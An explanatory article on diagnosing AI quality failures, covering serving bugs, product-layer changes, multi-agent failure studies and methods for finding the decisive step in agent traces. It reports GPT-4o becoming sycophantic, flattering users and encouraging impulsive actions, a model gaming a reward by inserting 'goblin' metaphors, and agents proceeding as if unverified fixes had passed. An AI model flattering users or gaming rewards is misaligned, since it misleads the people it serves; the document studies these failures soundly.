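Anthropic's public diagnosis changed as it learned more. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of them. The postmortem later described three bugs.

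Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked outputs by hand and tried new versions on small groups of users first. The company says its evaluations didn't capture the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right, and a bug ruins every reply to 0.8% of requests. The score falls to about 79.4%, but chance alone typically moves the score on a 500-question test by about 1.8 points. Engineers would need roughly 60,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

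A test for one specific symptom needs far fewer runs. Stray Thai characters should almost never appear in an English reply, so a few cases are enough to prove a fault. If they appear in 0.8% of replies, about 375 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect customers' requests going to a different one.

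Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't fully verify this, but the bugs explain the complaints well enough that there is little need to assume a secret policy.

### When the product changes and the model doesn't

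In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse again. This time the fault was in the product layer, the software between the user and the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays that made the program appear frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April.
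- On 26 March, it tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software delete that reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but progressively lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

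Anthropic confirmed that its API, through which other companies' programs use the same models, was unaffected. This helps distinguish a fault in the product from a fault in the model, because worse weights or serving software should also have affected customers who used the API without Claude Code. Willison (2026), commenting on the report, also concluded that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models did not cause them.

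The effort setting worked as Anthropic intended. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and the company misjudged whether its users cared more about quality or speed. Such a setting can greatly change how an agent behaves. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to extra high, with the same weights and surrounding software, increased the average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4. More actions don't guarantee a better result, but a user who didn't know about the setting could easily think they were using a different model.

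Anthropic found the harmful prompt instruction through ablation, which meant removing individual lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each removal. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had run before launch, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weeks of earlier testing had found no decline, so the result depended on having the right test as well as on removing the right line. Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone could have missed the effect.

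Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug that deleted old reasoning. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of these, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers.

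Users often blame the model for problems in the surrounding software, which programmers call the harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the harness alone by running 35 successive releases of one coding tool, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. Later releases used up to about twice as many tokens and tool calls, but the success rate showed no statistically significant improvement. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed small differences between releases, though it would probably have revealed a large and steady improvement.

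In the study, quality fell most often after changes to the harness code that communicates with the model or determines what goes into its input, so an engineer with many recent changes to check could reasonably start there. Every change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented as a specific example of decline had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

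An investigation can also end without finding one main cause. In October 2025, after complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a team at the company spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team compared chip types, software versions and prompts. The team also used features such as users' operating systems, the time of day and the hardware that served them to train statistical models that predicted whether users would keep using Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in the sampling software made some replies switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

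Part of the decline seems to have come from how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the model's input, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. Tibo reports that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, and that a growing share of sessions used them. Users could therefore get worse results over time even if nobody had changed the model. The team also found that a software update had added two newline characters to each request, but concluded that these made no difference. A change that coincides with a decline is often harmless, so finding one doesn't establish the cause.

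### Models that people run themselves

People who download an open model and run it on their own computers also have to manage the serving software and hardware. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program crashed in 431 cases. In another 239 it ran but did the wrong thing, usually by producing bad output, and in the other 35 it froze or ran too slowly. The table shows the causes of the crashes and the wrong behaviour.

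| Cause | Crashes | Wrong output or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory | 227 | 69 |
| User's configuration or commands | 104 | 70 |
| Data and numerical problems, such as damaged files | 46 | 37 |
| Bugs in the model's code or text processing | 35 | 63 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 431 | 239 |

Environment and configuration together account for 331 crashes (77%) and 139 cases of wrong output (58%). If a model starts producing nonsense after an update, software versions and settings are therefore worth checking before concluding that the model is bad. In one case, the output was malformed because an updated tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens) was incompatible with the serving software.

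Yu and colleagues call wrong output a "distinctive signature" of defects in the tokenizer and related text processing. Of 51 such defects, 41 led to wrong output. But these defects caused only 17% of all cases of wrong output, so a user who blames the tokenizer for wrong output will usually be mistaken. Wrong output is still a stronger reason than a crash to suspect these defects, because they caused only about 2% of crashes.

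The sample is skewed towards technical faults because the researchers searched for reports with words such as "error", "crash" and "bug", and because people are less likely to file a software report about a false statement than about a program that won't start. The most common type of bad output was meaningless text. The reports also date from before 23 April 2025, and newer tools may have removed some of these faults. The study is therefore good evidence about where to look when a self-run model crashes or produces garbage, but not about why models state falsehoods.

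### When training rewards the wrong behaviour

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Training had caused the problem by changing the model's weights in a way that OpenAI didn't want, while the serving software was running correctly.

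OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI gives each a weight. In simplified form, the total reward is

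*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is its weight.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI tested these changes separately and each looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.08 points in favour of the flattering reply. With any one change, the candid reply still scores 0.12 points higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.04 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

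OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and regret following its advice a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before launch, but none of those it used to approve updates specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these vague warnings because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

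The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it used thumbs-up ratings, as the training had, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well on both. A useful test would have measured something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model corrects a user who is confidently wrong.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights can remove a bad behaviour without revealing which part of the update caused it. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change, which takes far more computation than removing a line from a prompt.

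OpenAI traced a change in ChatGPT's word choice to a particular reward. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause, which began in earnest when GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

Comparing groups of users gave the first strong clue. ChatGPT offered several optional personalities, and "Nerdy" accounted for only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per reply were about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it. But that didn't prove that training was responsible, because the personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which might have encouraged the mentions by itself.

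OpenAI then compared replies to the same tasks during training, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to replies with the words. The figure would be expected to be nearer to half if the words had no effect on the scores. Mentioning goblins had apparently become an easy way for the model to earn a reward that the company intended for a playful style.

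The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI thinks the habit grew stronger because it trained later models partly on text written by earlier ones. It found many examples containing these words in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

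OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This is good evidence that the personality prompt was triggering the habit, but it doesn't show whether the reward signal caused it, because the weights stayed the same. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, though GPT-5.5 had already started training. For Codex, it added an instruction that discouraged mentions of goblins. A cleaner test of the reward signal would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the signal and one without, and compare how often each mentions goblins.

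## How teams of AI agents fail

Developers increasingly split long tasks among several agents, each with its own instructions and part of the work. Such a team can fail even if every agent could have handled the whole task well alone.

Suppose the shop replaces its assistant with three agents. One reads customers' messages, one checks the policy and one writes the replies. A customer writes that headphones she bought 45 days ago have stopped working. The first agent passes on only that she wants to return headphones after 45 days. The second correctly reports that the limit is 30 days, and the third refuses the return. She may have had a warranty claim because the headphones were broken, but the other two agents did not receive that detail, and no agent had the job of checking the reply against her message. A single agent would have had the whole message in its input when it wrote the reply.

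Long runs also give errors more chances to occur. If a run has 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result, only about 67% of runs succeed. A check partway through can raise that figure only if something then corrects the error. That never happened in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of these failures called MAST. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five software frameworks for running teams of agents. They noted failures without a ready-made list and continued until new traces stopped revealing new kinds. They identified 14 failure modes.

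Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high but was measured on only 15 traces. A language model did most of the labelling for the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had labelled, and people had also labelled about 83% of the failures it reported.

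| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), acting outside an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
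| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they show how common each type is among the failures, not the proportion of runs affected. The categories describe what went wrong in a run, but finding the step that caused it takes other methods.

In one trace from HyperAgent, a framework for fixing software bugs, a Planner agent was directing a team repairing a Python library for drawing charts. The Navigator, whose job was to find the relevant code, also worked out a possible fix but sent the Planner only the code. Later the Executor, whose job was to run tests, gave the Planner some output and added that it was "just an example". The Planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the fix had passed. A better channel between the agents might have delivered the Navigator's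 idea, but it would not have prevented the second mistake, because the Planner had received the warning.

The group names are only rough guides to what caused a failure. The most common mode under "misalignment between agents" is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which can also occur when an agent works alone. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched 242 traces with a misalignment label for cases where one agent clearly failed to account for what another knew or was trying to do. Only 39 met their criteria. The true number may be higher, because they also required each case to yield a clear test question. But they had already excluded 258 mathematics traces in which the "other agent" did little more than run the first one's code. An engineer who sees this label should therefore read the trace before redesigning how the agents communicate.

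### Changing the team but not the model

If a team improves when only its organisation changes, the model alone can't explain the earlier failures. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. In its traces, junior agents sometimes ended a discussion before the team had dealt with all the requirements.

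The researchers first made the roles clearer: only a senior agent could end a discussion, and the tester had to look for unusual cases. In another version, they added a check of the overall goal and sent the program back for more work until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review. On 32 requests for programs such as a chess game, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with clearer roles and to 40.6% with the added check.

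The larger gain was from 8 working programs to 13, which could be partly luck. On a larger standard set of short coding problems, success rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. The researchers also changed a system for solving mathematics problems. Clearer instructions raised its accuracy by about five points with both models tested, but a new three-agent structure produced a statistically significant gain with only one. These experiments show that reorganising a team can help, but they give a poor estimate of how much.

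MAST mostly describes models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers have since tested much stronger models and looked more closely at why teams behave differently from single agents.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People are often slower to deal with a problem in a group than alone, because each can leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also happens in teams of AI agents.

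In one experiment, single agents and teams had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Since treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, no program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

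With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the traces suggest why. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on patient data, so they discovered fewer missed cases. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete program, found harm and attempted a fix, the difference was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

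This analysis alone is not strong evidence of cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them. The model that labelled the traces also had access to the number of cases each program had missed, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The attempted remedies are a better test of cause.

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
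| Review of each coder's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | No reliable improvement |
| Coders report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
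| Safety lead and specification together | Reliably restored single-agent results |

Giving one agent both the responsibility and the authority to fix problems usually worked, but making every agent responsible did not, as one would expect if responsibility had been diffused. The written specification seems to have helped in a different way, since it did not make agents more likely to test the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts. In the shop, the equivalent of a safety lead would be an agent that compares each reply with the customer's original message and can rewrite the reply.

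The explanation fits a second task less well. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, teams again did worse on safety, and combining the lead and the specification was again the most reliable remedy. But the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also tested only Claude models.

### Teams whose agents serve different people

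Agents may also share a resource while working for different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. The study used five 2026 models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue of software changes. Teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator in every setting, though not with every model and set of instructions.

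In the computing setting, researchers' agents had more jobs to run than the shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size, probably because no agent had been setting priorities for the group.

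Group bookings failed for a different reason. When one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, her agent nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order. But when that agent placed the order, it had the message in its input only 47% to 67% of the time; otherwise, the message was still waiting to be read.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed bookings under several conditions. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns, so many of the failures would not have repeated anyway. When only a lead agent could place the order, the rate was 47.4%, hardly any better. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the rate was 73.1%. A lead helped when nobody was setting priorities, but not when the problem was unread messages, so an engineer needs to know what caused a failure before choosing a fix.

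The coordinator didn't need to negotiate, and it also received every user's request directly. But missing information does not explain all the failures. In some clinic scenarios, facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to get these patients an appointment in time, at least one agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of cases. Instructing the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator achieved 84.3% without these instructions.

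### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Some developers have several agents answer the same question and discuss it, in the hope that they will correct each other. A trace published by Cemri and colleagues shows how this can fail. The agents had to work out how long a painter would need to finish a 12-room job at seven hours per room, with five rooms already done. One agent answered 14 hours and another correctly answered 49. When the first agent reviewed the other's solution, it confirmed each step but still claimed there was a calculation error, and gave 14 as its final answer.

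Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer. They found a failure to recover from or correct an error in 94.9% of them. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error, so their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative than this figure.

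| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persisting with a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates, so the failed ones differed mainly in how the agents dealt with errors. The agents tended to keep whatever view most of them held at the start. When that view was wrong, they reached the right answer only about a third of the time.

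Giving the agents better evidence helped more than adding agents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Expanding the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overrode a correct minority. These results come from debates among openly available models, the largest with 120 billion weights, so they may not hold for the leading commercial models or for agents that work mainly through files and tools.

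### Does the structure of the team matter?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of model, structure and task, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the difference varied greatly between tasks.

On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. The agents could research news, company filings and operations in parallel, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 56.8%. Agents that worked separately scored 17.0%. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A coordinated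 team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. The extra messages used up part of a fixed budget.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text in the traces. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Amplification also did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

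In comparisons like these, it is easy to mistake the effect of a team's access to information for the effect of its structure. A team that makes more searches than a single agent may do better because it finds more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to avoid this problem by giving five structures the same model, tools and prompt template. The systems forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. No difference between two structures remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the study could have missed modest differences, but it is a reason to doubt claims that any one structure is much better than the others.

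Teams can also fail because their members are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. The agents in a group received either the same number in their prompts or nine different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, and with two models the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both. Yet the groups with different numbers completed more requests, presumably because agents with the same input tended to crowd onto the same service. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this failure.

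### Have better models reduced these failures?

Some failure modes seem to become rarer as models improve. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of the three models they tested, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the least accurate. Gemini never lost the conversation history, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 24% of runs. But even Gemini often found the right signals and then stopped before confirming its diagnosis.

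These results come from one agent working alone, so they provide little evidence about coordination. On coordination, the evidence from newer models is mixed. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but the smallest on the news recommender, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. In the shared computing setting, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 12% for Sonnet 5 teams, but this was still slightly below the 32% that Sonnet 5 achieved as a single coordinator. A better model can therefore improve a team's results without eliminating the loss from dividing the work.

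None of these studies reran MAST's frameworks and tasks with models from late 2026, which would be the most direct test. Such a test would have to count failures per run, because a category's share of failures can rise even when its failures are no more frequent. If better models halved system design and misalignment failures but left verification failures unchanged, verification's share would rise from 23.5% to about 38%.

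## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A taxonomy such as MAST describes how a run failed, but not at which step. To repair the system, an engineer usually looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The problem often becomes visible only several steps later.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to refund the headphones she bought two weeks ago. The shop's records show two pairs, one bought 14 days ago and one bought 45 days ago. The trace has seven steps.

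| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for her orders under a misspelled name | No orders |
| 2 | Searched again with the right spelling | Two orders for headphones |
| 3 | Chose the older order | No error message |
| 4 | Looked up the returns policy | 30 days |
| 5 | Calculated the age of the order | 15 days too old |
| 6 | Asked the refund tool to confirm | "Return period expired" |
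| 7 | Told the customer that she can't have a refund | Wrong answer |

The run went wrong at step 3, although the tool's message at step 6 looks like the start of the trouble. Steps 4 to 6 were correct for the order the agent had chosen. Step 1 was a mistake, but the agent recovered from it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the decisive error a formal definition. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with a correct action at step *t*, so that the earlier steps stay as they were and the later ones change to fit. Step *t* is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. If several steps qualify, the definition picks the earliest:

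*t*\* = min {*t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

In the shop's trace, the agent could still have corrected the run at step 7 by noticing the other order. Steps 3 and 7 therefore both qualify, and under the rule, step 3 is the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that everything after the correction also goes right. Taken literally, this makes step 1 the decisive error, because an agent that spelled the name correctly and then made no other mistakes would have succeeded. If the agent instead continues by itself after the correction, it will probably choose the wrong order again, so step 1 is no longer the decisive error. Letting the agent continue is more useful to an engineer because it shows what the correction achieves. But the agent can act differently each time it continues, so a step can only be said to raise or lower the chance of success, not to determine the outcome.

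### Asking a model to read the trace

The cheapest method is to give the trace to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. To test it, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the systems, whose runs last at most 10 steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose runs last up to 130. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and the researchers checked whether GPT-4o could find them in three ways:

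- It read the whole trace at once.
- It read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake.
- It chose the half of the trace that contained the mistake, then halved that half, and so on until one step remained.

The percentages below average the results for the two types of system, with and without the right answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per Magentic-One run |
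|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Search by halves | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |

Different methods were best at identifying the agent at fault and the step where the run went wrong. The best accuracy for finding the step, 14.2%, was barely better than guessing, and reading the whole trace was worse than guessing.

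A model that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents, but it can easily miss one important line in a long log. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which this method picked a step containing the words "Error" and "file not found", when the cause was an earlier, badly worded web search. A model that goes step by step judges each step without seeing the later ones, so in the shop's trace it might stop at the misspelled name. A search by halves can't recover from a wrong choice. It needs six choices to get through 64 steps, and if each is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time.

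All three methods' accuracy in identifying the exact step fell to nearly zero in runs of more than about 90 steps. Each method was often wrong about single runs, but its totals across runs correctly showed which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often. The shop could use such a method to decide which agent to work on first, but not to explain one customer's refund.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five recent commercial models on Who&When in October 2026 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs, finding the right step in 52% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long runs, at 39%. Naming the agent is now much easier than naming the step. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of long runs but the right step in only 36%.

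These figures are imprecise because they seem to come from a small test. All the scores for long runs are multiples of about 3.57 points, or 1/28, which suggests that the test used about 28 traces. Opus 4.8 would then have found the step in 11 traces, only one more than GPT-5.6 Terra. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 28 is about 24% to 58%. The ranking of the new models could therefore be due to chance, though their improvement on GPT-4o is too large for that.

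### Signals inside a model

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model that gives the wrong step might still contain information about the right one. They studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. As each model processed a trace, a probe of its internal numbers scored every step, and the highest-scoring step counted as the probe's answer.

For all seven models, on both short and long runs, the probe found the decisive step more often than any of three prompting methods did. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompting method found the step in 14% of short runs and the probe found it in 48%. On long runs, the figures were 7% and 29%. The best commercial models still did better than any probe.

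The name "knows-but-won't-say gap" may be too strong for this result, because the probes were trained on traces with labelled steps and the prompted models were not. A probe could learn the labellers' habits, such as blaming a certain kind of agent or steps near the start, without detecting what went wrong. A useful control would be a probe given only each step's position and the name of its agent.

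A second experiment gives the claim some support. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text it draws on, that tended to focus on the decisive step. They then fed the step these heads selected into the parts of the model that write the answer. This raised the smallest model's accuracy on short runs from 24% to 38%. So the information can reach the model's answer, although the researchers again needed labelled traces to choose the heads.

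Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, needed far fewer labels. Their method learns from runs that are known to have failed, without labels showing where they went wrong. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the method treats a step as suspicious if its internal representation fits the usual patterns badly. However, steps after the decisive error often look worse than the error itself, a problem they call "downstream contamination". In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent many later steps trying and failing to recover. The method therefore estimates how much each later step drew on each earlier one, and shifts suspicion back to the earlier steps in proportion.

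The method found the exact step where the run went wrong in 48% of short runs and 34% of long ones, using a model with 9 billion weights. The researchers used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose settings, but none to train a probe. This makes it less likely that signals of this kind only reflect labellers' habits. A company can apply the method to a commercial agent, because a separate open model can read the agent's trace.

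### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

If the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, an engineer can look for actions that mostly occur in the failures. Programmers have long used this idea to find faulty lines of code. One of their standard formulas is the Ochiai score,

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *s*)),

where *F* is the number of failed runs, *f* is the number of failed runs that contain the component, and *s* is the number of successful runs that contain it.

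Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 runs failed. One component appears in 18 of the failures and 20 of the 80 successes, so it scores 18/√(20 × 38), or about 0.65. Another appears in every run and scores 20/√(20 × 100), or about 0.45. The score is calculated by multiplying the share of failures that contain the component by the share of its runs that failed, then taking the square root. These shares are 90% and 47% for the first component, and 100% and 20% for the second. Since 20% is also the failure rate for all runs, the second component's presence doesn't help predict which runs will fail. It still scores 0.45, so the scores are useful only for ranking components.

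Ge and colleagues adapted the method to agents. They reran each failed task in Who&When 20 times and used a language model to group actions that meant the same thing, because two logs rarely describe the same action in the same words. Plain Ochiai ranked the decisive step first in 21.7% of cases. Their own formula, which also accounts for repeated actions and how active each agent is, raised this to 29.4%. A diagnosis took about 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent rerunning the task and processing the logs.

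The method needs both failed and successful runs, because if every rerun fails, any action that appears in all of them gets a perfect score. It can also rank a consequence above its cause. Suppose the shop's agent chooses the wrong order in 18 of 20 failed runs and ends all 20 with a refusal, but does neither in successful runs. The wrong choice scores 0.95 and the refusal scores 1. An engineer should therefore check the earliest high-scoring action before blaming the highest-scoring one. Even then, the comparison identifies what usually goes wrong with a task, and the run a customer complained about may have failed for another reason.

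### Following the information from step to step

A dependency graph helps to separate causes from consequences. Each step is a point, with an arrow to every later step that used its result. In the shop's trace, arrows run from step 3 to step 5, then to step 6 and the refusal. No later step used the empty result of step 1, so the mistake there is ruled out as a cause of the refusal.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build such a graph, mark suspicious steps and trace how their effects spread. In one example, agents compared two rankings of films. One agent fetched a table at step 12 and another compared the rankings at step 16. The result at step 19 was five films in common, but the correct number was six. The table from step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the fault lay in the comparison at step 16. Without the link back to the table, an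 investigator could not have told whether the search or the comparison had left out the film.

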